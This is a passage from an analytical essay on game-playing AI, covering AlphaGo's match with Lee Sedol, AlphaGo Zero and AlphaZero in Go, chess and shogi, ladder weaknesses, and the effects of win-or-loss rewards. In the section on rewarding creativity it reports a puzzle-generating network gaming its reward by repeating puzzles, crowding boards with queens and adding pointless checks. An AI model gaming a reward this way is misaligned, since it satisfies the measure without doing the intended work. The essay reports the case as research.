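In 2018, an amateur tested the position on an early Leela Zero network. Although the network had learned without human games, it never considered the wedge for White in about five million playouts. When the amateur played the wedge, Leela Zero made the same wrong reply as AlphaGo and matched its moves until move 83, then chose differently. It played out the rest of the game against itself, and Black won. This suggests AlphaGo could still have won after its mistake, but the evidence is weak because a program playing both sides may overlook the same things for each.

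The wedge probably didn't work against correct play, but that doesn't make it a poor choice. Lee was losing and needed to give AlphaGo a difficult problem. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion from the time, Solomon argued that the wedge was the best move available rather than a bluff, and also the most complicated and the most likely to make AlphaGo err. Song Taegon, another professional commentator, thought Lee had started to understand how AlphaGo played.

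AlphaGo may have made the same sort of error two days later, in game 5. Redmond thought its move 48 resembled its mistake in game 4, but this time AlphaGo recovered and won after 280 moves. Later in 2016, the forum user wineandgolover wrote in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* that the fault was reportedly gone, citing a secondhand account of a talk by DeepMind's Aja Huang.

### What two moves can show

A network trained on human games gave moves 37 and 78 nearly the same probability, about 1 in 10,000. Since a human played move 78, such a low probability isn't evidence of a specifically machine-like idea. It shows that the network predicted exceptional moves poorly, whether a human or a machine played them.

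Judging by later programs' analysis, move 37 was sound against any opponent. Move 78 worked because AlphaGo answered it wrongly. The two moves show that a program could choose a good move to which its network, trained on human games, gave a very low probability, and that a program strong enough to beat Lee four times could misjudge a position badly enough to lose.

Moves 37 and 78 don't show how often a program finds a surprising strong move or how often a human exposes a program's weakness. The five games contained 1,033 moves, and people remember these two because they were surprising and the player who made each one won the game, so they aren't a fair sample. People would have called an odd move in a lost game a blunder. AlphaGo also learned from human games, so move 37 is limited evidence of what self-play alone can discover. Lee found move 78 during an ordinary game, with no chance to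 train against AlphaGo, so game 4 is little evidence of how the program would have done against a deliberate attack.

### The tenth anniversary

In 2026, DeepMind's account of the match centred on move 37. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, published on 10 March, wrote that with "a single creative play" AlphaGo had demonstrated the potential of AI and signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. He also wrote that the match heralded the modern era of AI. He was more tentative in an interview with Fast Company Middle East (2026), saying that "maybe", looking back, it had been the beginning.

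민 reported in a Korean newspaper article, *하사비스 “알파고의 37수, 제미나이와 노벨상의 뿌리”*, that Hassabis traced AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, back to the search and learning methods that had proved effective in AlphaGo. Dean counts several later DeepMind systems as descendants of AlphaGo, including ones for chip layout and olympiad mathematics, but thinks AlphaFold shares little with AlphaGo beyond the name.

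Lee contributed an essay to Google's blog. By 민's account, he called AlphaGo a guide to the future and said its main lesson was that the age of AI was close. He argued that setting standards, choosing a direction and making value judgements remain human work.

The two men met again in Seoul on 29 April. In The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026), Hassabis presents moves 37 and 78 as a contrast between machine creativity and human intuition. Wu interprets them in nearly the opposite way. He sees move 37 as the intuitive one, a judgement about shapes, and notes that a modern network favours the move before it searches at all. Move 78, in his view, led into precise tactics, where people can still sometimes beat programs.

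Lee sounded more troubled than he had in March. He said AlphaGo had made him feel like a frog in a well that takes its small patch of sky for the whole world, and he warned against losing control of AI. *'알파고 아버지' 허사비스 "AGI 시대 5년 내 도래"* (김, 2026) reported that he also said most of the room for human creativity in Go had disappeared. At a separate anniversary event in the same hotel that day, Hassabis played a short exhibition game against Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin's move 18 was much like AlphaGo's move 37.

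## Go, chess and shogi learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games, so they are better evidence than move 37 of what a program finds on its own. Both rediscovered much of what people already knew, but also came to prefer some moves that experts had avoided.

### AlphaGo Zero's match results

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days. After 36 hours, according to Silver and colleagues, it outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the time limits of Lee's match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips built for neural networks), while its opponent used 48.

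DeepMind then trained a network about twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games of self-play. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, 89–11. The result shows that a program doesn't need human games to play at this level. Master also kept AlphaGo's handcrafted features and fast playouts, so the result doesn't show that human games held it back.

For a closer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate moves from human games on an online server. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

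Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's progress as smooth. *ELF OpenGo* gives some reason to be careful with such rating curves. If a rating only compares each version with the one before, it rises whenever the newest version wins, even if the program has become worse against older versions. When Facebook's researchers played many versions of their own program against each other, they found a stretch of training in which it had become weaker, which the usual rating did not show. This matters less for AlphaGo Zero's main results, which come from matches against separate programs.

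### What it played in the corners

Silver and colleagues published games from different stages of AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. After three hours, it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. A game from hour 70 has several battles and a complicated ko fight, and White wins by half a point.

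During training, ELF OpenGo's middle game and endgame improved at almost the same rate, while moves 1 to 60 lagged slightly behind. The researchers measured this by checking how often the program agreed with a stronger one at different stages of the game. They wanted to test whether a program that learns from final results would learn the endgame first and the opening last. They traced the lag in the opening to some early overfitting.

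Go openings mostly start in the corners, where players have developed many standard sequences called joseki. Silver and colleagues list five joseki, common among professionals, that AlphaGo Zero found during training, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. Nobody had shown it these sequences, so the fact that it found them suggests that much of traditional corner play was sound, or at least good enough to appear in games between strong players.

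Other sequences came and went. After ten hours, the program's favourite was a weak corner move. By hour 47, it was the 3-3 invasion.

The 3-3 invasion is a response to a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from the two nearest edges and is a common way to claim a corner. The opponent plays underneath that stone, on the 3-3 point, and usually lives there with a small territory. The player with the 4-4 stone gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Early in the game, such a wall can influence a large open area, so teachers traditionally advised waiting until other stones had made it less useful. The self-play programs often invaded during the opening anyway.

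Silver and colleagues say that the sequence AlphaGo Zero preferred at hour 47 was already common in professional games, and that the program later discovered and preferred a new variation. The sequence contradicted the teaching mainly in its timing, which depends on how much the wall is worth. A person might judge the wall's worth from proverbs and earlier masters' games, while AlphaGo Zero's value network learned it from the results of self-play games in which one side had the wall and the other had the corner.

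361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, an analysis by a Go enthusiast, ranks the early invasion as the biggest blind spot in human Go. The analyst thinks the second-biggest may be a corner pattern that people have played since at least 1881. AlphaGo seems to avoid it, perhaps because it leaves Black's stones with no good way to make eyes. The analyst adds that AlphaGo may rate the pattern only slightly lower than the alternatives. This caution is sensible because a program that always plays its top-rated move will avoid a slightly worse move as consistently as a terrible one.

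AlphaGo Master also played the early invasion, so the move doesn't depend on learning without human games. But Master and AlphaGo Zero choose different moves in some positions. In one corner position that 361points examines, Master usually connects its stones solidly, while Zero attaches a stone to an opposing one. Both programs are much stronger than people, and neither move has to be the only correct one.

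### Stronger play, fewer human moves

Silver and colleagues measured how often each network's top choice matched the move a professional had played. They also measured the network's error in predicting the winners of professional games. A network that called every position even would have an error of 0.25.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
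| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

("Blocks" are groups of layers, so the last network is the deeper one.)

AlphaGo Zero was worse than the imitator at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. (One sentence in the manuscript reverses the result for predicting winners, but the figures in its table are clear.) The difference in predicting winners is partly by design, because DeepMind gave that task only a hundredth of its normal weight when it trained the imitator.

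Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The percentages only weakly support this. The gap between the two 20-block networks is about five points, and AlphaGo Zero still matched the professional's exact move about half the time, out of hundreds of legal moves. In many of the other positions, several moves may have been equally good. The larger and much stronger version agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one, though you'd expect it to agree less often if getting stronger meant moving steadily away from human play.

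Similarly, ELF OpenGo's agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46% after roughly 8% of its training, but the program kept getting stronger for most of the rest. The later improvement must have come from the positions where it already disagreed with professionals, from better judgement of who was ahead, or from both.

### The trouble with ladders

Silver and colleagues were surprised by how late AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which are among the first things a human beginner learns. In a ladder, the defender's stones have one liberty left. The defender extends them to gain a second, the attacker fills one of the two, and the pattern repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board. If the stones reach the edge, the defender loses them all. If they meet another of the defender's stones first, they escape, and the attacker's stones are left full of weaknesses.

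A stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the first move of a ladder is brilliant or disastrous. Go players trace the ladder's diagonal path by eye, commonly looking 30 or more moves ahead (Facebook AI, 2019).

The search described earlier isn't well suited to following ladders. Each visit normally adds one new position to the tree, so following a 30-move ladder to its end takes at least 30 visits down a single line. Until then, the program relies on the network's predictions for unfinished ladders, and if those are wrong, they also skew the average value.

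The ELF OpenGo researchers collected 100 ladder positions and tested their program on them throughout training. Its ladder play fluctuated. Each time they lowered the learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes to the network), the program's ladder play got worse and then recovered. Using 6,400 search visits per move instead of 1,600 generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training.

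They suspect the type of network is at fault. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the board, which works well for local shapes, but they think it lacks a natural way to represent a ladder and memorises particular cases instead. Distance alone probably isn't the obstacle, because a 3 × 3 filter passes information one point further with each layer, and a 20-block network has 39 such layers, enough to cross a 19-line board about twice. The network could in principle follow a ladder from corner to corner, but it doesn't reliably learn to do so in training.

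*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether the networks represent ladders internally. The researchers collected about 1.66 million ladder positions from online games, half of which ended in escape, and trained a small extra output to predict the result from a network's internal activations. This can only work if the activations contain the relevant information. Their results agree with ELF OpenGo's finding that programs of the AlphaZero type struggle to recognise ladders fully, which helps explain why Wu gave KataGo information about ladders directly.

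ELF OpenGo also had trouble with ladders while winning all 20 of its games against professionals. In some of those games, its estimate of its chances of winning dropped suddenly, which the researchers attribute partly to its weakness with ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't keep it. A perfect record can therefore hide weaknesses if the program is strong enough elsewhere to recover from them.

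### The chess match and its critics

AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games, which would have taken a single chip about five years. After four hours of training, AlphaZero passed Stockfish in test games at one second per move. Stockfish, an open-source engine, had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and at the time judged positions with rules that people had written and tuned.

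In the first match DeepMind announced, in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for hard ones, a feature its developers had worked on carefully. He said its hash table, the memory that stores positions already analysed, was far too small for the number of processors it was using. The version of Stockfish was also a year old.

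These complaints were fair, and the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues dealt with most of them. In the new match of 1,000 games, each player got three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the TCEC.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
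| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |

Counting a draw as half a point and turning the 2018 score into an Elo difference gives

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.5745}{0.4255} \approx 52$$

The same calculation for 2017 gives 100, so AlphaZero's lead was about half as large under the fairer conditions. Some of the drop may be due to the longer games, because stronger play on both sides tends to produce more draws. AlphaZero still won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner.

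The main match still used the 2016 version of Stockfish, so DeepMind ran further matches against the newest development version, from January 2018, and against a variant with a strong opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. Because the book always gave the same replies, AlphaZero had to vary its opening moves at random to avoid repeating games, which made it lose some games. DeepMind also ran matches that started from popular human openings and from the positions used in the 2016 TCEC. AlphaZero won all these matches.

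The hardware is harder to compare because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs, and AlphaZero would have been far too slow without them or something similar. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. AlphaZero still won the match when DeepMind gave it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. A modest hardware advantage is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although there is no agreed way to convert between TPU and CPU computing power.

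DeepMind ran all these matches itself, and outsiders couldn't repeat them without the program. The best independent evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built on AlphaZero's published method. In 2019, it beat a newer Stockfish in the final of the TCEC, whose organisers set the conditions. That result confirms that a program of this kind could beat the best conventional engine, though it doesn't confirm the exact score of DeepMind's match.

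### How AlphaZero played chess

AlphaZero rediscovered openings too. Its untrained network gave every first move about the same probability. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that advancing the king's pawn two squares, one of the most popular human first moves, became established within about 1% of the training time. The network then learned to put 80% of its probability on four of Black's 20 possible replies.

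Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019) and described several patterns in them.

One strategy AlphaZero often uses in chess is to push a rook's pawn, which stands on the edge of the board, toward the enemy king. If the pawn reaches the sixth rank, next to the pawns that shelter the king, it takes away a square the king might need to escape. The threat can last for the rest of the game, even after most pieces are gone.

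AlphaZero also gives up pawns or pieces with no immediate way to win them back, in return for open lines, more active pieces, or an opponent whose pieces can hardly move. In DeepMind's 2018 announcement, Silver and colleagues quote Sadler on how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". He says it plays to keep its own pieces as mobile as possible and its opponent's as immobile as possible. It also keeps its own king safe, which gives it time to bring up more pieces for a slow attack.

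AlphaZero's reward, which depends only on the game's result, plausibly explains why it gives up pawns to restrict enemy pieces. The programmers of a conventional engine had to decide how much mobility was worth a pawn. AlphaZero's value network has no such preset rule, so if positions with a pawn less and a trapped enemy rook usually end in wins, it rates them highly.

Sadler and Regan had generous access to the program and their comments appear on DeepMind's site, so they aren't neutral judges. The famous attacking games are also a selection and aren't typical of games between these programs, since 84% of the games in the 2018 match were draws.

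### One game against Stockfish

The first of the 20 games that Silver and colleagues published with their paper shows how a long-term sacrifice works. AlphaZero played White. In chess notation, columns are lettered a to h from White's left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side.

The game began 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4, a well-known line of the English Opening. Stockfish soon exchanged a bishop for one white knight and then a knight for the other. After White recaptured with 11.gxf3, Stockfish played 11...Qf6, attacking both the pawn on f3 and the rook on a1. AlphaZero protected the rook by blocking the queen's line with 12.d4 and gave up the pawn. On move 16, it let the queen take another pawn, on h2.

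White was now two pawns down, which is often enough to lose a game between strong players. But losing those pawns had opened the g- and h-columns for White's rooks, and Black's king was at the other end. Stockfish had also used many moves on the pawns, moving its queen seven times between moves 11 and 20.

AlphaZero castled queenside and later used two more moves to put its king in the corner at a1, where Black had no easy way to threaten it. It advanced in the centre only after that, with 24.e4, 25.c5 and 27.e5. By move 29, Black had two extra pawns, but its bishop on c8 and rook on a8 still hadn't moved and were taking almost no part in the game.

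AlphaZero then played 30.d5, moving a pawn to a square where Black could take it. From d4, the pawn had blocked White's bishop on b2, and moving it opened the bishop's diagonal to the knight on f6 and the rook on g7, which were protecting Black's king. Stockfish took the pawn with 30...exd5, and AlphaZero retreated its other bishop to d3, where it pointed at the king's remaining pawns. White was three pawns down, but both bishops and a rook on the open e-file were now aimed at Black's position.

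Silver and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's search for the move 30.d5 at stages from a hundred to a million simulations. The program considered 30.c6, a different pawn move, before it selected 30.d5. At 60,000 positions per second, a million simulations take about 17 seconds.

Stockfish had to give back material to hold off the attack. Once both queens were off the board, AlphaZero had an extra bishop and won the endgame.

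### Had people played like this before?

Chess players already knew all of these ideas. Nineteenth-century masters routinely gave up pawns for quick attacks. Tigran Petrosian, world champion in the 1960s, was famous for giving up a rook for a less valuable bishop or knight to get lasting control of the position. Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster, was known for pushing his rook's pawns. Sadler compares AlphaZero's games to "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past", which suggests a familiar kind of chess played unusually well.

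I think the objection is right about the individual ideas, but it overlooks that AlphaZero gave people a new way to judge them. A human player's sacrifice may succeed because the opponent gets nervous or short of time, but AlphaZero's sacrifices worked against an engine that examined about a thousand times as many positions per second and made few simple mistakes. According to Silver and colleagues, Sadler was also impressed that the program could play this way across a very wide range of positions and openings. AlphaZero's main contribution was therefore probably evidence that such play is sound more often than people had assumed. Later researchers looked inside its network to test whether it also contains ideas that people lack.

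### Shogi

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on shogi for 12 hours and played it against Elmo, the program that had won the 2017 world computer shogi championship. AlphaZero won 91.2% of the games overall and 98.2% as Black, the side that moves first in shogi. This implies that it won about 84% as White, if it played each side equally often. Silver and colleagues report that it won 46% of its games when it had a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

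The shogi result was much more one-sided than the chess result. Ignoring draws, a 91.2% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because frequent draws narrow the rating gaps in chess. Computer shogi was also less mature, and its best programs had only recently beaten human champions.

AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human shogi openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move.

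AlphaZero's handling of its king struck professionals most. Shogi players normally move the king toward one side early on and build a "castle" of defenders around it, because captured pieces can return on almost any empty square and an exposed king may come under attack from several directions at once. DeepMind (2018) quotes Yoshiharu Habu, then the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, as saying that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory. He found that the program stayed in control even though the move looked perilous to a human.

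A king in the centre has more ways to escape, and a player who doesn't build a castle can use the saved moves elsewhere. Both advantages depend on calculating the danger accurately on every move. A program can do that more reliably than a person, so the strategy might be sound for AlphaZero but bad advice for most people. Habu's comment is one expert's impression, and it doesn't include data on how often the king moved to the centre or how much that helped.

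### Chess and shogi engines in 2026

Stockfish has changed since DeepMind's matches against it. In 2020 it adopted a neural network for judging positions, using a design that Yu Nasu had developed for shogi. The network is small enough to run quickly on ordinary processors, so Stockfish could keep its fast conventional search. Its developers later trained the network on data from Leela Chess Zero and, by 2024, had removed the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish has won most TCEC seasons since 2020 and is generally considered the strongest chess engine in 2026, with Leela Chess Zero a long-standing rival.

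Learned evaluation replaced handwritten rules almost everywhere, but AlphaZero's style of tree search did not replace the older kind. Stockfish was trained on Leela's data, so its evaluation of positions comes partly, though indirectly, from self-play.

The best shogi programs are now so evenly matched that moving first often decides the game. Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*, a reprint from the Asahi Shimbun, reports that a newcomer called Hisui won the 36th World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2026. It finished first of 55 programs, ahead of Ryfamate on a tiebreak. In the final league, the first player scored 83.9%, or 23.5 points out of 28. This is a small sample, because the eight programs played each other only once.

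A later tournament, the 7th Denryu-sen, produced a similar figure even though the organisers had tried to help the second player. Morooka (2026), in *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に*, put the first player's winning rate at about 80%. According to the article's text on HeadTopics, the first player started with 3 minutes on the clock and the second with 10, and a game that ended in repetition counted as 0.6 of a win for the second player and 0.4 for the first. Among human professionals, the first player has usually won just 52 or 53% of games.

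A shogi programmer known as Yaneurao told Morooka that AI coding tools had helped many more teams build strong engines over the previous six months. He thinks the top programs now lose when they move first only if their prepared openings contain a flaw. This doesn't prove that shogi is a win for the first player, because the programs share many methods and may all be missing a defence that works.

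The organisers now need rules that give the second player a fair chance, and Morooka suggests that AI might help find them. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had already used AlphaZero to explore how altered rules would change chess.

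## What a win-or-loss signal rewards and what it ignores

Suppose a Go program must choose between two moves. Move A wins by 1.5 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5. Move B wins by 20 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 20. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for A and 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for B, so the program should play A. But B has the larger expected margin, 16 points against 1.35.

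Choosing A makes sense if only the result counts, as it does in a tournament. Wu notes that strong human players in many strategy games also favour simple moves when winning and look for complications when losing. But the same reward also leads programs to play moves that lose points without improving their chances of winning.

### Slack moves and desperate moves

Go programs often play slack moves, which give up points for no good reason, near the end of a game they are winning. Michael Redmond, reviewing games that AlphaGo played against itself, often found that a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left had shrunk to half a point by the end. The leading side never gave up enough points to lose.

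Some of these moves, like move A, give up a point or two but remove a risk. Others give up points without removing any risk. Late in a won game, several moves may win with near certainty, so their values are practically equal and the search does not favor the one worth more points. The choice then depends on the prior probabilities and on small errors in the value network.

Something similar happens in chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero on a version of chess in which players may capture their own pieces. In about 1% of these self-captures, AlphaZero took its own queen, mostly for no reason and in positions it was already winning. It gets +1 whether it wins in 40 moves or 140, so losing a queen it no longer needs does not reduce its reward.

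When a program is far behind, its moves also have nearly equal values, because almost all of them lose. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161 in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, both threats that Lee could easily refute. They lost points or future opportunities, but for the program a loss by 30 points is no worse than a loss by one.

The search's averaging may add to the problem, because an empty threat with many bad replies and one good one can temporarily score higher than a quiet move. The search also models the opponent as a copy of the program, so little steers it toward problems that only a different opponent would find hard.

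In a handicap game, the stronger player starts far behind. The program estimates its chances as if its opponent were equally strong, so when the opponent has several extra stones, nearly every move looks lost. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that programs trained only to win play such games badly. A human teacher would catch up gradually and wait for the weaker player's mistakes.

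### Why KataGo also counts points

Rewarding the margin itself, the obvious fix, makes a program reckless. A program that maximised the expected margin would still choose move B if B won only 54% of the time, because B's expected margin would be 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points, more than A's 1.35. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* argues against using the raw score because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

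Wu's score term for KataGo avoids this because it levels off for large margins. With the term's weight at 0.4 and a predicted margin of zero, the total is about 0.92 for move A and 0.97 for move B, so KataGo would play B. It would switch to A if B's chance of winning fell below about 88%.

Wu also re-centres the term on the predicted margin. If it were always centred on an even game, KataGo would gain only about 0.0025 from one more point when 40 points behind. With re-centring, a point is worth about 0.013, equivalent to two-thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning, however lopsided the game is. This helps the search choose between moves even when the winner is clear. According to KataGo's documentation, the program therefore plays well in handicap games when far behind and makes fewer slack endgame moves when winning.

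The training games help too. In 5% of them, Wu gives Black extra moves at the start, up to three on a full-size board. KataGo also plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, partly because it can still learn from the score after the result is settled.

SAI, another Go program, solves the problem differently. It can add an imaginary bonus or penalty to its score and maximise its chance of winning with that adjustment. If it is well ahead, a large enough penalty makes the game close again, so it has to keep finding good moves. *SAI* (2019) reports a game on a 9 × 9 board in which SAI, playing Black, beat the professional-level player Oh Chimin by 1.5 points, even though White's komi was 13.5 points, six more than usual. This was a single game on a small board, and SAI still made some suboptimal moves.

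Slack moves also matter to anyone who learns from these programs. If a program is trained only to win, the move it ranks highest in a won position may be a poor one to copy.

### One good plan is enough

A program trained on a win-or-loss signal gets no extra reward for winning by a larger margin, winning elegantly, making moves that people can understand, or having a second plan in case the first fails.

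Self-play can eliminate equally good moves by chance. Wu notes that when moves have equal value, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to their prior probabilities. Training then copies that division, so an early preference for one of two equal moves can persist. Later in a training game, AlphaZero plays only its most-visited move, so it gets little experience of the other.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, note that AlphaZero networks from separate training runs prefer different moves in the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening. They asked whether a team of deliberately different players would solve positions that a single AlphaZero gets wrong.

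### Rewarding variety

Zahavy and colleagues trained ten players that share one network, with an extra input that specifies which player the network plays as. Player 0 received only the usual reward for the result. The other nine received a weighted sum of that reward and a diversity reward.

To measure diversity, the researchers calculated how often each player's pieces stood on each square, on average. Call these averages $\psi_i$ for player $i$ and $\psi_j$ for the teammate whose averages are closest, and let $d$ be the distance between the two. If $\phi$ describes where the pieces are now, player $i$'s diversity reward is

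$$\left(1-\left(\frac{d}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\;\phi\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j)$$

The product on the right is large when the pieces stand where player $i$ puts them more often than its teammate does. If the two players are too alike, with $d$ below the target distance $\ell_0$, the bracket is positive and the player is rewarded for being different. At the target distance this reward is zero, so only winning counts. Beyond it the bracket is negative, which discourages the player from playing badly just to be more different.

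The players developed different habits. They castled at different times, and only one often pushed its g-pawn to make room for a bishop. In 3,233 standard openings, the players together chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each used 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65.

Many of the test puzzles were fortresses or similar positions, in which one side has far more material but can't break through. People composed them to fool chess engines, and AlphaZero tends to evaluate these draws as wins for the side with more material. The researchers first tested an ordinary AlphaZero with a shorter training run. It solved less than 4% of the Penrose set, 53 puzzles that include positions of a type made famous by the physicist Roger Penrose.

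They then let AlphaZero start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 96%. The win-or-loss signal was therefore enough for AlphaZero to learn these positions, but it had lacked games that reached them. What it learned transferred only partly to other positions. When trained on part of the set and tested on the rest, it solved 88%, but when trained on one Penrose position and tested on a different one, it solved only 12%.

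For the main comparison, none of the programs could train on the puzzles. Each player searched the position separately, and a rule that did not use the solution then selected one player's answer. To guard against overconfidence, the rule selected the least optimistic of the players with nearly the highest value estimates. The table gives the team's gain over player 0 alone, in percentage points.

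| Puzzle set | Five players, shorter training, 1 million simulations | Ten players, full training, 100 million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| STS, about 1,000 multiple-choice puzzles | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Challenge, a small set of multi-step puzzles | +2.2 | 0 |
| Penrose | +2.9 | −0.6 |
| Hard Talkchess, 200 puzzles collected by engine enthusiasts | +11.1 | +9.2 |
| Lichess, about 500 puzzles that engines find hard | +7.3 | +1.7 |

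The gains were smaller with the longer search and training, and on three of the five sets they almost vanished. Player 0 was already at least as good as an ordinary AlphaZero on most sets, so the table doesn't show the whole benefit. Often a player on the team found a correct answer, but the rule failed to pick it.

A team also gets several attempts at each puzzle, which could explain its advantage. The researchers tested this by giving player 0 the same number of separate searches on the Lichess puzzles, and the varied team still solved more.

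In matches against an ordinary AlphaZero, player 0 alone scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo. It had the same reward as AlphaZero, so the improvement probably came from the more varied games and opponents it met in training. Choosing a different player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, a lead of about 50 Elo.

The 50 Elo figure should be interpreted with care. The matches started from 74 openings, and the researchers chose the player for each opening based on its results in other games from that opening against the same opponent. This is more like choosing a specialist after long preparation than a team deciding what to do in an unfamiliar position. The games were also very fast, with about a tenth of a second per move.

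### Rewarding creativity

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, DeepMind researchers Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) tried to reward creativity more directly. They trained a network to generate chess positions, first by imitating puzzles from the website Lichess and then by reinforcement learning. A position earned +1 if it passed two tests, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal.

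The first test was uniqueness. The best move had to give a much better chance of winning than the second-best, by at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. The second was counter-intuitiveness, which the researchers measured mainly by how deeply Stockfish had to search before it found the best move. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses the same tests with another type of generator, writes the second one as

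$$0.8\cdot\frac{\text{depth}}{50}-0.1\cdot\frac{\text{value of captured piece}}{9} > 0.1$$

A position counts as counter-intuitive only if Stockfish needs a search depth of at least 7 to find the best move when that move captures nothing. The minimum rises to 13 when the move captures a queen, worth 9 points, because taking a queen is an obvious thing to try. Feng and colleagues set the weights using 84 positions that people had sorted into counter-intuitive and ordinary.

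The generator soon learned to earn the reward without producing creative puzzles. It repeated the same high-scoring puzzle or filled the board with extra queens and knights. It also created positions where the defender could give pointless checks, which delayed Stockfish without making the puzzle more interesting.

The researchers responded by requiring each new puzzle to differ enough from earlier ones in both position and solution. They gave no reward for a puzzle with more pieces of any kind than a normal starting position, and they penalised the network for moving too far from the Lichess puzzles it had first imitated. After this training, 2.5% of its positions passed both tests, up from 0.22%, compared with 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles.

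Eight strong players then rated 40 puzzles from 0 to 3 without knowing where they came from: ten from each of four sources.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet of generated puzzles, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Generated puzzles, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
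| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The paper's claim that generated puzzles beat book puzzles on creativity holds only for the booklet, whose puzzles experienced players picked from the best candidates. Even there, the lead of 0.09 is small compared with the spread in the ratings (standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39). Puzzles selected using the reward alone scored below the book puzzles but well above the ordinary Lichess ones. The reward was useful for finding promising positions, but people were better at picking the most creative ones.

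Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, also reviewed the booklet and praised its creativity. They weren't entirely independent, because the researchers had taken their ideas about creativity partly from books by Avni and Levitt, and Sadler had worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero.

### The same reward under new rules

Tomašev and colleagues kept the reward the same and trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, each with one small change to the rules. In torpedo chess, for example, pawns can advance two squares on any move, not just their first. In another variant, pawns can also move sideways.

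The researchers estimated each piece's value by fitting a simple formula that predicted a game's result from the difference in the two sides' pieces. The table gives these values in pawns, along with White's average score in games at one minute per move.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | White's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 50.8% |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 51.3% |
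| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 54.0% |
| Sideways pawns | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 50.5% |

The piece values for ordinary chess are close to those beginners learn. In the sideways-pawn game, pawns are so useful that a knight is worth less than two of them, and AlphaZero often traded on those terms, although nobody had programmed in the pawns' higher value.

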